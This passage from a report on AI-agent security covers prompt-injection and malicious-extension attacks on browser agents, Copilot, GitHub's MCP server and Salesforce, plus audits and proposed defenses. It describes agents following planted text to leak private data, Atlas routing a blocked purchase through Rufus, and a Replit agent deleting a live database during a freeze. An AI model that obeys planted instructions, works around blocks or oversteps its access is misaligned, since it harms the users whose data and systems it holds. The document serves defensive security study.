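| Gemini in Chrome | The browsing history | The agent deleted live servers in the user's Amazon cloud account |
| Copilot in Edge | The browsing history | The agent leaked all of the user's private browsing history |

The company calls these "zero-click" attacks. The user still asks the agent for something, such as a summary of the inbox, but doesn't have to click on anything the attacker sent. The history attacks need one click, by the user or the agent, to plant false entries that the agent later takes as facts about the user.

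As in cross-site scripting, Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome actually ran the attacker's code in an open page, with that page's full authority. Zenity got the agent to run the code using the extension's own tool for running scripts in a page. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks the user before acting.

OpenAI had stopped Atlas from pressing Amazon's final purchase button, so Atlas asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. The request came from the user's signed-in session, and OpenAI's limit did not apply to Rufus. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* still credits OpenAI with taking security seriously, and contrasts Atlas with other agentic browsers that could reach the user's local files.

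SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported in August that the Atlas and Claude attacks remained unpatched. OpenAI had acknowledged the report it received in January, and planned to shut Atlas down on August 9. Anthropic, which received its reports in December 2025 and January 2026, had classed them as "informative", a label that bug-reporting programs generally use for findings that need no immediate fix. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reported that some of the five vendors issued patches and others said the behavior was intended. That is a fair description of an agent that reads one site and acts on another, since users ask for that, but it is much less convincing when the agent shares a whole Google Drive after a request to summarize some email.

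Researchers reported further attacks through web pages in November. *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how security researchers at NebuSec used one page to exploit flaws in Muse, Meta's AI product, reaching private chats and taking over a cloud machine. The researchers say the flaws have been fixed. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) describes a group of flaws in the browsers inside five programming tools: Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. A malicious page could steal credentials, read local files and get an agent to turn off its own safeguards. Developers often keep passwords and access tokens on the same machine, so a page that escapes from one of these browsers can reach much more than the websites they have visited.

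### Malicious extensions

An extension is a program, such as an ad blocker, that a user adds to the browser. A malicious extension can take control of an agent without hiding text in anything the agent reads. However, the attacker must first get the user to install it, whereas anyone can post hidden text in a Reddit comment.

The broadest demonstration is BragJack, which Gal Weizman of Forever Security published in September 2026. It affected Gemini Live in Chrome, Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains that in all of these products, a model on the vendor's servers directs a browser component that can see the screen or act on pages. The component takes commands only from a trusted web page owned by the vendor. Browsers don't let extensions command the component, but they let some extensions change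 web pages. Weizman's extension altered the trusted page and sent its commands from there.

BragJack is more like the Tymshare compiler case than text-injection attacks are. The component checked where the command came from, and the check passed. The attacker did not have to convince a language model that a stranger's text was an instruction. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) calls this technique "prompt forcing" because the extension supplies the agent's complete instructions. Training a model to ignore commands in web pages wouldn't help much, since these commands arrive through the channel the vendor uses. But vendors can fix this kind of flaw with ordinary engineering, by keeping extensions away from the trusted page.

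In Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the extension could direct the agent. Trent writes that in one demonstration the agent summarized the user's emails and sent the summary out. In Chrome itself, the extension could not direct the agent, but it could read local files and switch on the camera and microphone.

Google had already fixed the Chrome flaw in early January 2026, after Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says it had reported it. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on July 2. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists both, with severity scores of 8.8 out of 10 for Chrome and 4.2 for Edge. The Hacker News points out that the other three findings have no entry and are based on Forever Security's own account. However, Forever Security lists rewards of $7,000 for Comet, $900 for Opera Neon and $600 for Claude in Chrome, which suggests that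 those vendors accepted the reports.

An extension with permission to change every page could already read an open Gmail tab without any agent. The agent matters more when the extension has few permissions, or when the attacker wants something extensions cannot normally reach, such as local files. A LayerX finding from May 2026 is a strong example. CyberScoop reported that any other extension, even one without special permissions, could plant hidden instructions for Claude's Chrome extension and use Claude to reach Google Drive files, email and private code on GitHub.

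Weizman's next disclosure, *ThisBash Escape*, published on November 4, described an attack that went from the browser to the operating system. Claude Dispatch lets people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on their computer. Weizman found that an extension able to control the claude.ai website could use Dispatch to run code through Claude Desktop. The extension could also approve the permission prompts itself, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026).

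The extension could be on a different computer from the one it attacked. If an employee signed in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, an extension in their browser at home could run code on the laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features, including remote control of its coding agent, let a website direct an agent on a computer in the same way.

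### Finders' interests and evidence of criminal use

Most of these findings come from companies with products to sell. Brave makes a competing browser, and Unit 42 recommends Palo Alto Networks' own browser on the page that describes the Chrome flaw. Akamai, a large internet security company, bought LayerX shortly before its head of product marketing gave an interview about the attack for Techstrong TV's *Inside BioShocking*. Zenity announced $125 million in new funding during the week of its Black Hat talks. Forever Security offers product demonstrations alongside its research.

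Vendors acknowledged several of the demonstrations, paid for some and changed their products in response, so the security companies' commercial interest is not a good reason to disbelieve them. University researchers with no security product to sell also attacked ChatGPT Atlas successfully, and OpenAI and Perplexity declined their report, according to the University of Washington. Commercial interest has more effect on which results get published. A security company gains little by announcing a failed attack, so the number of published attacks can't be used to estimate how vulnerable the products are.

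The disclosures also don't identify any victims. The Hacker News states that BragJack is a demonstration, not an attack observed in actual use, and the accounts by Brave, Trail of Bits, LayerX and Zenity describe only their own tests. The absence of identified victims is weak evidence that criminals haven't attacked browser agents, because a hijacked agent uses the same cookies as the customer, and a website checking its records afterward would have trouble telling them apart.

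Criminals use malicious extensions against people who use AI. Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025) collected 5,551 AI-themed extensions released on Google's extension store over nine months. Their paper, *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, describes criminals who disguise extensions as AI tools to steal data or redirect web traffic. Microsoft investigated a group of fake AI assistants with about 900,000 reported installs and found activity in more than 20,000 organizations. Those extensions collected web addresses and conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. They copied what users typed and did not take control of an agent. However, they show that it is easy enough to get a malicious extension into a victim's browser, which is the first requirement of an attack like BragJack.

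The closest case of criminals giving orders to agents involved skills, which are packages of instructions that users add to an agent to teach it a task. Zenity found that attackers had copied legitimate skills, let the copies build up a good record, and then added instructions to search developers' computers for passwords and keys. The affected family of skills had more than a million installs, though this is not a count of people who lost data. Vercel, which runs the registry, and GitHub removed the listings within hours of the disclosure. Like Brave's Reddit comment, the attack relied on agents following planted text, but it targeted secrets on developers' machines and build systems and did not need a browser agent to move data between sites.

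## Reported failures in workplace assistants, cloud services and desktop agents

An agent can carry data across a boundary without opening a web page. Many companies give their staff an assistant that searches the email, documents and chat messages in the company's cloud account. The assistant has the same access to internal records as the employee using it, but it also reads text from outsiders, because anyone can email an employee or fill in a form on the company's website.

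### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and gives the passages it finds to a language model together with the question. Only members of the organization can use Copilot, but it also searches email from outside the organization.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot developed by the security company Aim Labs. An outsider emails an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question about work, the search retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model follows instructions in the email, picks out sensitive information from its context and puts it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then tries to load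 the image, which sends the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft had anticipated much of this. It used a classifier to keep injected instructions away from the model, removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and let the page load images only from approved hosts. Aim Labs got past all three defenses. Injected instructions were hard to detect because office emails often ask the recipient to do something, and Ravia notes that the attack email could pass for one of these. The image restriction failed because one approved host, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch an outside address on request. Trail of Bits found a similar weakness in agentic browsers, where data left through sites that the browser permitted.

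Ravia compares Copilot's model to a "suid binary", a program on Unix-like systems that runs with its owner's rights, whoever starts it. Tymshare's compiler, with its license for the system directory, was much the same. The outsider had no right to the company's documents, but Copilot could read them, and the outsider's email determined what Copilot looked for and where the result went.

Ravia calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation". It occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. The definition is useful because it depends on where a piece of text came from, not on whether the text looks malicious. Consent is difficult to judge, because an employee who asks Copilot to draft a reply to a customer's question does want it to look up internal data in response to an outsider's email.

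The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had retrieved. It worked only if the search retrieved the attacker's email. Ravia says this happened for questions on various topics but doesn't give a success rate. According to Ravia, no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack, so most organizations that used Copilot were probably at risk.

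Microsoft confirmed to Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers, and *EchoLeak* (2025), a scholarly case study, also records no criminal use of the attack. This is better evidence than the lack of known victims among users of browser agents. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and the stolen data would have passed through a Microsoft service, so the company could presumably check its logs.

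Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia doesn't explain what the patch changed. Microsoft may have changed how Copilot treats outside email or only closed the routes by which the data left.

### Public issues and private code on GitHub

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which their owners can make public or private. Anyone can post an issue, usually a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub provides an MCP server that lets an agent read and change repositories using its user's account.

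Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that starts with a GitHub issue. The researchers set up a user with several private repositories and a public one for a Pac-Man game, then posted an issue containing malicious instructions for the agent on the public repository. The user asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent read private repositories and published what it found in a pull request, a proposed change to the game's code that anyone could read. The pull request revealed details of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

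This is about as clear an example of a confused deputy as Hardy's. The user's account had the right to read the private repositories and write to the public one, so GitHub correctly approved each request. Whoever wrote the issue could not read the private repositories, but chose what the agent would collect and where the agent would send it. Invariant Labs says that the server's code contains no flaw and that GitHub cannot solve the problem by changing the server alone.

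Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, which gives an attentive user a chance to stop the leak. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" instead. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* presents this as the researchers' suspicion, not a measurement, but it is plausible for users who have to approve dozens of requests a day.

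Invariant Labs proposes a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the leak, and software can enforce it without interpreting any text. But it would obstruct ordinary work, because a developer who changes a shared library often has to update programs in other repositories that use it. The published rule covers only GitHub's tools, so data from another connected service, such as a mailbox, could still end up in a public pull request. The company promotes its own software for enforcing such rules.

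In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scan is free and should stop some of the most damaging leaks, since a stolen token can give access to other systems. It probably would not have stopped Invariant Labs' demonstration, which leaked a salary and a plan to move abroad, because such details lack the recognizable format that access tokens usually have.

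Willison describes a similar attack outside GitHub, on the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes project-tracking software. This single server can read private data, read issues that strangers have posted, and post replies those strangers can see. Willison recommends removing its ability to post such replies, because it is hard to see what else Atlassian could fix. In a note to customers, Atlassian calls connecting an MCP application to its products "a customer-elected action" and suggests precautions. Customers who follow them still have to decide which combinations of access are dangerous, which is not obvious from an agent's list of tools.

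### Web forms and Salesforce's customer records

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep records of their customers and sales. Its Agentforce platform lets a company build agents that work with those records. Another feature, Web-to-Lead, stores entries from a public form on the company's website as records of possible customers.

The security company Noma found that someone could put instructions for an AI agent into a Salesforce Web-to-Lead form, an attack it named ForcedLeak. The text would stay in the database until an agent processed the record, and could then lead the agent to send out other customer data. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma notified Salesforce on July 28, 2025, that the flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, and that it affected any organization using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on. This does not show how many organizations lost data.

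The attacker in this case had permission only to submit a form, but the agent had access to the customer records, and the attacker could use the form's text to control which records it sent and where. The attack was harder to notice because Salesforce's software saved the form, which made the attacker's text part of the company's own records. An agent that trusted company data more than web pages would have trusted that text.

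In a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, a company spokesperson said the patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* adds that Salesforce also secured an expired domain that attackers could have used. When a company lets a domain lapse, someone else can register it and exploit any software that still trusts it.

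Neither change stops an agent from following instructions in a form. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an April entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reported that Capsule Security had found new injection flaws in Agentforce and in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Attackers could again extract corporate data using public forms. Both companies patched the flaws. Salesforce had the same kind of entry point less than a year after ForcedLeak, which suggests that the earlier patches closed one route for data to leave without solving the underlying problem.

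### A bug at Asana

Asana, which makes software for organizing teamwork, released an MCP server on May 1, 2025, so that customers could query their Asana data from AI applications. On June 4 it discovered that the server could show one organization's data to users from another. In notices quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana said that the exposed data could include projects, teams and tasks, and that the cause was a bug in its code, not an attack. According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, Asana told the press that roughly 1,000 customers were affected, out of more than 130,000 paying customers.

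Asana took the server offline from June 5 to June 17, according to status notices in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). It notified customers on June 16, offered them logs, and asked them to delete any data that belonged to someone else. Customers then had to reconnect to the server themselves. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organization's data.

A comparison with the injection attacks shows why this was an ordinary isolation bug:

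| Case | Boundary | Authority used | Who chose the target | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Between an organization and outsiders | The employee's access to email and files | The sender of an email | Probably most organizations using Copilot |
| GitHub's MCP server | Between private and public repositories | The user's GitHub account | The author of a public issue | Users whose agents could read public issues and private code |
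| ForcedLeak | Between customer records and outsiders | The agent's access to customer records | Whoever filled in the form | Organizations using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead |
| Asana's MCP server | Between one customer organization and another | The server's access to many customers' data | Nobody, according to the notices | About 1,000 customers |

Nobody planted instructions at Asana, and the language model doesn't seem to have caused the failure. A conventional program sending the server the same request would presumably have received the same data. Gallo's four conditions might still fit, since the server used its own access to answer a user who had no right to the data, but Karp's definition does not, because no one designated another organization's records. Lyons notes in The Register that Asana's incident report gives no details of the coding error, so outsiders can't tell which check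 was missing.

Asana's engineers could find the faulty code and correct it, whereas Invariant Labs could not point to any such code in GitHub's server. An agent can still make an ordinary isolation bug harder to clean up. If the agent mixed another company's tasks into a summary, the user might never have noticed where they came from, and would not know what to delete.

### Why a local agent has its user's permissions

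When one program starts another on a desktop computer, the second normally runs under the same user account. Many MCP servers are local programs that the agent starts, so they normally run under the user's account too. A server that looks up addresses on a map can therefore open the user's letters, just as the game Alice started could open her tax return.

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out that MCP defines the messages between programs but leaves applications and their developers to enforce limits. A malicious server could read the keys a developer uses to sign in to other machines and send them to an attacker. Broad permissions can also cause harm without an attacker. Bühler and colleagues cite a coding agent on Replit, a programming service, that deleted a live database during a freeze on changes because it had access and misinterpreted empty inputs.

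AgentBound controls MCP servers with permissions modeled on Android's. Each server comes with a manifest listing the kinds of permission it needs, such as reading files or using the network. Its AgentBox component runs the server in an isolated container that starts with no permissions. The user then approves specific folders and web addresses.

For example, an agent that documents a program might use one server for files and another for web pages. The user lets the file server read the code and write to only one documentation file, and lets the web server contact only one site. If a poisoned tool description leads the agent to try to send a copy of the code to a stranger and erase the original, the container blocks both actions. Permissions this narrow are close to Hardy's capabilities.

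Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests listing the permissions that 296 popular MCP servers need. According to these manifests, 83% of the servers needed network access, 74% needed to read files and 49% needed to write them. An attacker could use a server that has both file-reading and network access to steal data, so many servers would need those permissions limited to particular folders and addresses.

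The paper reports that 80.9% of the generated manifests were correct, but this figure is based on only 21 verdicts. The researchers asked the developers of 96 servers to check their manifests, and 74% did not respond. About 17 developers accepted the manifest, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it and are not counted in the percentage.

In a separate check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 individual permissions, or 96%. Most servers need only a few of the 17 possible permissions, so even a blank manifest would probably have agreed on around four-fifths of the 816. The whole manifest matched for 28 of the 48 servers. Most errors were missing permissions, which might stop a server from working but would not expose data.

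In tests with malicious servers, AgentBox stopped nine attacks that tried to reach files, commands or web addresses outside the approved ones. It added an average of 0.6 milliseconds of delay. It could not stop attacks that stayed within a server's permissions. In one, a time tool's description contained instructions to redirect cryptocurrency payments, which the agent would make with another server's wallet tool. The wallet tool was supposed to make payments, and the container could not detect that an attacker had chosen the recipient.

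AgentBound would not have stopped the GitHub leak, because GitHub's tool server has to contact GitHub, and that is where the private data went. AgentBound protects a computer from a malicious tool server much better than it protects a user from an agent that misuses a legitimate one.

### Separate accounts for agents in Windows

Microsoft gives the agent its own user account. The rules that keep Bob out of Alice's files can then also keep her agent out until she grants it access.

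Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the test version, in which the agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user continues to work in another. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it is then on for everyone who uses the computer. An agent can request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In newer test versions, the user can choose whether each agent may open them always, only after asking, or never. Local MCP servers registered with Windows also run in the workspace by default.

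A separate account should keep an agent out of many sensitive places, such as the folder where the user's browser stores its cookies. It also produces better records. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that the agent's actions run under its own account, so Windows can distinguish them from the user's. A website that receives the user's cookie cannot tell whether the user or the agent is acting.

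However, many people keep their tax returns, contracts and family photographs in the six folders, and one permission covers all six. An agent that may read Documents and use the internet can still send a document to the wrong person. The separate account also does little to keep websites apart. Once a user signs the agent in to webmail and a bank, it has sessions at both, much as a browser agent would. Microsoft warns that injected instructions could lead an agent to leak data or install malware.

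Microsoft's principles also require that an agent never have more permissions than the user who started it. This addresses the example from Siu and colleagues in which an employee learns everyone's salary from an agent with broader access. The rule doesn't help against EchoLeak or the GitHub attack, which needed only the user's own permissions.

By October 2026 Microsoft had added Execution Containers, which use a policy to limit what an agent can reach. In its announcement, Microsoft acknowledged that customers could otherwise feel they had to give agents unrestricted access and hope for the best. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that the containers had become generally available, and that Microsoft would soon let companies manage them centrally for agents built to use them. Companies will still have to write policies narrow enough to help. As with AgentBound,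 a policy about files and addresses also can't determine who chose the action.

### Agents built into the operating system

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, objects to giving agents this kind of access at all. In a talk at the South by Southwest festival in March 2025, Whittaker described an agent that finds a concert, buys tickets, adds the date to a calendar and messages the user's friends. The agent would need access to the browser, a payment card, the calendar and the messaging app. It would have to read this data unencrypted and would probably send much of it to a model on a company's servers. Whittaker argued that such agents threaten the separation between applications and the operating system.

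Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipients' devices can read them. The device has to decrypt a message to display it, and the operating system can then read the screen. On a phone, the operating system stops other apps from opening Signal's files, but Signal has no comparable protection from the operating system itself, so it has always had to rely on the system not reading its messages. An agent built into the operating system reads the screen as part of its normal operation, so messages can leave the device even if Signal's encryption has no flaw.

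Signal had already faced a version of this problem with Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the screen so that users can search their past activity. In May 2025 Signal made its Windows app block screenshots by default, using a setting intended for copyrighted video. It warned that this could interfere with accessibility tools such as screen readers. This supports Whittaker's point that an application can defend itself only with the controls the operating system provides, and that those may be crude.

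One objection to Whittaker's argument is that people are entitled to share their messages with a program, just as they can show them to a friend. Encryption doesn't stop a recipient from passing a message on. The argument is therefore strongest when the system gives an agent access by default or when users can't reasonably foresee how much it will read, and weaker when a user knowingly gives an agent access to one conversation for one task.

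Microsoft's agent workspaces address part of Whittaker's argument, though Microsoft did not describe them in response to it. The feature is off until an administrator enables it, and the agent has only a limited view of the user's own desktop, so it should not be able to see a Signal window that Alice has open there. Microsoft also says it will defend the workspace as a security boundary, which means treating a way around it as a flaw to fix. In October 2026, Microsoft's head of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, said that Windows provides "the most secure platform for agents" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*).

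The workspace helps only while Alice keeps the agent away from Signal. If she wants it to message her friends, she has to let it into the app, where it can read what they have written to her. Alice and the computer's administrator decide whether to allow this, and Signal and her friends have no say. An operating system could address more of Whittaker's objection by letting an application mark some content as off limits to agents, and enforcing that without blocking screen readers.

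## What shipping browser agents can reach: three audits

Attack reports usually cover only the products that failed. Three research teams have run the same tests on several products and reported all the results. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested whether agents read and act across origins. Lee and colleagues examined what an attacker gains by taking over the process that displays a page. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, measured what agents reveal to websites during ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved.

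### Frames, tabs and passwords

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They built small websites on two domains and put different facts about Alice on the pages. On one page Alice liked cats, and in a frame embedded in that page she liked horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice liked according to the website. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame.

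The researchers used the same method for other tabs, for text further down a page, for hidden text, and for text that appeared only in a browser with a particular cookie. They also tested whether an agent could read what the user had typed, type into a page or run a script there, and whether it used what it learned on one page to answer questions on another. One success counted as a yes. After a failure, they tried at least three times in new chats, because agents don't always respond the same way.

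| Product | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Reads a masked password | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, in signed-in mode | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, otherwise | No | Only through chat memory | No | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in its "Auto Browse" mode |
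| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

All seven agents saw pages as the signed-in user would. The four that read frames from other origins could also type into pages. An attacker needs both abilities, because the agent has to read the data and then type it somewhere the attacker can collect it.

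The remaining agents did not read any frames, even those from the page's own origin, which the same-origin policy would have allowed. This is probably a side effect of giving the agents very little information, not an attempt to apply the policy. For example, Firefox's button for summarizing a page writes a visible prompt that contains only the outer page's text.

Copilot in Edge did not seem to detect frames, but it was the only agent that read tabs from different origins without asking. It could not type into a page, so it had no obvious way to pass on what it read. However, the researchers tested only typing and scripts, and data can leave by other routes. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, sent data out through the URL of an image in an answer.

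Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude read text in frames from other origins only when it was visible on the screen. Roesner and Kohlbrenner infer that both agents read these frames from screenshots. To hide a frame from such an agent, a browser would have to cover it in the screenshot as well as remove its text.

The same two agents read passwords that the page displayed as dots, so they don't rely on screenshots alone. Claude was the only agent that ran its own scripts in pages, including in frames from other origins. It could because it is an extension with permission to access every site, whereas the other agents are built into their browsers. Zenity later used Claude's script tool in the attack it presented in August.

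### The theft on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. Their page held a form and a frame from another origin. Following instructions on the page, the agent included the frame's contents in a summary and entered the summary in the form, which sent it to the attacker's server. They also demonstrated the reverse, using the frame to steal data from the page around it.

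The second direction is more worrying. A bank can forbid other sites from embedding its pages, and cookie settings can stop the browser from signing the user in inside a frame, so an attacker who embeds a bank's page will usually get nothing of value. But an advertisement is already embedded in a page the user has chosen to open. The University of Washington gives the example of an ad on an email site that takes information from the user's messages.

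OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That objection has some merit. The researchers describe the demonstration's injection as simplified, and in their basic test of whether agents follow a page's instructions, the user had asked the agent to do what the page specified. The demonstration proves that data crosses between origins once Atlas follows a page's instructions. It is weaker evidence that Atlas would have followed a hidden instruction when the user wanted only a summary. Zenity's WhatsApp attack on Atlas supplies much of the missing evidence.

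Chrome, Claude and Comet met the preconditions for the same theft but refused the simple instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not look for a stronger one, since other researchers had already shown that such injections exist. The refusals are not much reassurance, because Brave and Zenity had more success against Comet and Claude with better instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also got Claude to follow instructions in a frame from another origin and alter a page, though only after the user confirmed.

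The tests also can't separate what an agent is unable to do from what its model declines to do. The difference matters because rewording a prompt may get past a refusal but not a missing ability. Firefox's agent clearly never receives the text of a frame. Atlas outside Agent Mode is harder to judge because it sometimes included frames in its summaries in early trials but never did in the final ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the model may have been withholding text it could see, though OpenAI may also have changed the product between trials.

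### False facts in an agent's memory

Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet for all the animals Alice liked. It correctly listed seven, which it had collected from earlier chats and pages. Atlas and Gemini also combined information from different sites on at least some attempts.

A hostile page could exploit this mixing without instructing the agent. If the agent had read a page on which Alice liked monkeys, it might have added monkeys to the list. Roesner and Kohlbrenner inferred this risk from the mixing they observed, but did not test it. They also describe a more serious case, in which an agent reads a phishing site that imitates the user's bank and displays a false phone number. The agent may recognize the site as fake, but when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, it may recall the number without recalling where it came from. This seems plausible because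 Atlas confused its sources when the researchers asked it to keep track of named tabs.

A filter that looks for instructions in web pages would not help here, because the page contains only a false statement. As in Rajani and colleagues' example, the attacker influences what the deputy writes but does not choose a target.

Memory can also preserve instructions. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) report that attacks using instructions planted in agents' memory files succeeded in both the current session and later ones. Their success varied by system, model and the attacker's objective.

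### Replies from vendors and seven proposals

Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the Washington report and responded thoughtfully, according to the paper. Accounts of the other four vendors differ. The paper lists OpenAI as having declined and Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity as not having replied. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's web page, which they updated on April 15, lists Firefox as having both declined and never answered. The first entry is probably a slip for Perplexity, because the university's later account names Perplexity and OpenAI as the two that declined. The web page names Microsoft's Edge among the products with stronger security, and gifts from Microsoft supported part of the research.

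Roesner and Kohlbrenner doubt that better-trained models or more warnings will be enough. Models can't offer guarantees, and people who see many permission requests stop reading them. They propose seven directions for the design of agentic browsers:

1. Define exactly how web pages and agents may communicate.
2. Run a separate, isolated agent for each origin.
3. Keep a reliable record of where every piece of information came from.
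4. Track or limit the movement of information and actions between origins.
5. Reserve certain sensitive actions for the human user, through controls an agent cannot operate.
6. Work out from the user's request what the task is and which permissions it implies.
7. Agree on common rules across agentic browsers.

They take some encouragement from the history of site isolation. When browsers moved frames into separate processes, engineers had to rebuild find-in-page so that it worked without leaking text between processes. A word search only has to report matches, but an agent that emails a summary of an article has to move text from one site to another, so isolating agents by origin would need some approved way for them to exchange data. The sixth proposal is also the problem that Gallo's definition leaves open.

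The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. The web page only advises caution, particularly with Claude in Chrome because it can run scripts in pages.

### Forged requests from a page's own process

Lee and colleagues studied two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven agentic extensions for Chrome. The most popular extension, Sider, had six million users. The researchers assumed the attacker had already used a bug to take over the process displaying a hostile page. This is a demanding assumption, but site isolation exists for this situation. The researchers found that from 2023 to 2025, Chrome averaged at least one published flaw every two months that let an attacker run code inside a page's process.

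In an ordinary browser, an attacker who controls one page's process needs a second flaw to read other sites, but an agent removes that need. The component that communicates with the language model receives the user's typed requests as messages from another part of the browser or extension. In eight of the nine products, the hijacked process could send the same kind of message, and the agent accepted it as the user's request. WebPilot was the exception because it only summarizes pages and has few powers to misuse.

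A second attack used the same foothold to read the agent's stored data, and it worked on all nine products. Seven exposed the key to the user's language model service, and the other two exposed names and email addresses. Five of the extensions also exposed the user's chat history.

The researchers combined these attacks to make Nanobrowser write a phishing email based on the user's past conversations and send it from the user's Gmail account. They also made BrowserOS open a paper on a test copy of a conference submission site and send the abstract to the attacker. They used known flaws in an older version of Chromium that have been fixed in current versions, but Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers lag behind on such fixes.

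A forged request, as in the BragJack attack, reaches the model through the channel reserved for the user, so the model has no reason to refuse it, whereas it may recognize and refuse an instruction injected in a web page. When the researchers used page text to ask for several steps in a row, the attacks failed, but with forged requests the agent carried out long sequences of steps.

Lee and colleagues trace the attacks to two causes. The agents did not check where a request came from, and they let processes that display web pages reach their stored data. They recommend that agents accept requests only from the panel where the user types, keep page processes from reaching stored data, give those processes only the information they need, and prevent text in pages from overriding the user's request.

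The first three recommendations are ordinary engineering. The information missing at Tymshare is available here. The browser's main process attaches the true source to every message, and a hijacked page cannot change it, so the developers only had to check where each message came from.

BrowserOS fixed the reported flaws, and the other vendors had not replied when the paper went to press. BrowserOS also replaced its request-receiving component with a small server on the user's computer. Lee and colleagues found that any web page could send forged requests to this server, so the attack became easier because it no longer required taking over a process first. It closely resembles cross-site request forgery, but it targets an agent instead of a website.

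The fourth recommendation is harder to carry out. The researchers built a version for BrowserOS and Nanobrowser in which the agent makes its plan without seeing the page, and a second model compares each proposed action with the plan and the user's request. They tried it against 100 injected instructions per product:

| | BrowserOS before | BrowserOS after | Nanobrowser before | Nanobrowser after |
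|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections that succeeded | 89% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 20% | 14% | 27% | 29% |

Each injection asked the agent to open an unrelated web address, the kind of action a relevance check should catch easily. LayerX's game would be a better test because the theft was part of the task. Lee and colleagues call the drop in BrowserOS's task completion modest, but the agent completed almost a third fewer tasks than before. With only 100 tasks, some of that difference could be chance.

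### What agents give away without an attacker

Ukani and colleagues examined eight agents: Comet, Claude in Chrome, ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner, Amazon's Nova Act, Browserbase's Director, Browser Use, and Claude Computer Use, which operates a whole desktop. They made 15 measurements of each and counted a concern only when an agent created a risk that its underlying browser would not have. They found 30 concerns, at least two in every product. The total is a poor guide to severity because seven of the 30 are simply that a product needs a language model on a company's servers.

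In the most revealing test, the researchers asked each agent to find the lowest price for shoes, starting from a page that linked to two product pages on other domains. They had already told the agent about a fictional user named Sarah, including her email address, zip code and password. One version of a product page showed the price and offered a discount in exchange for personal information. Another showed the price only after the visitor supplied that information.

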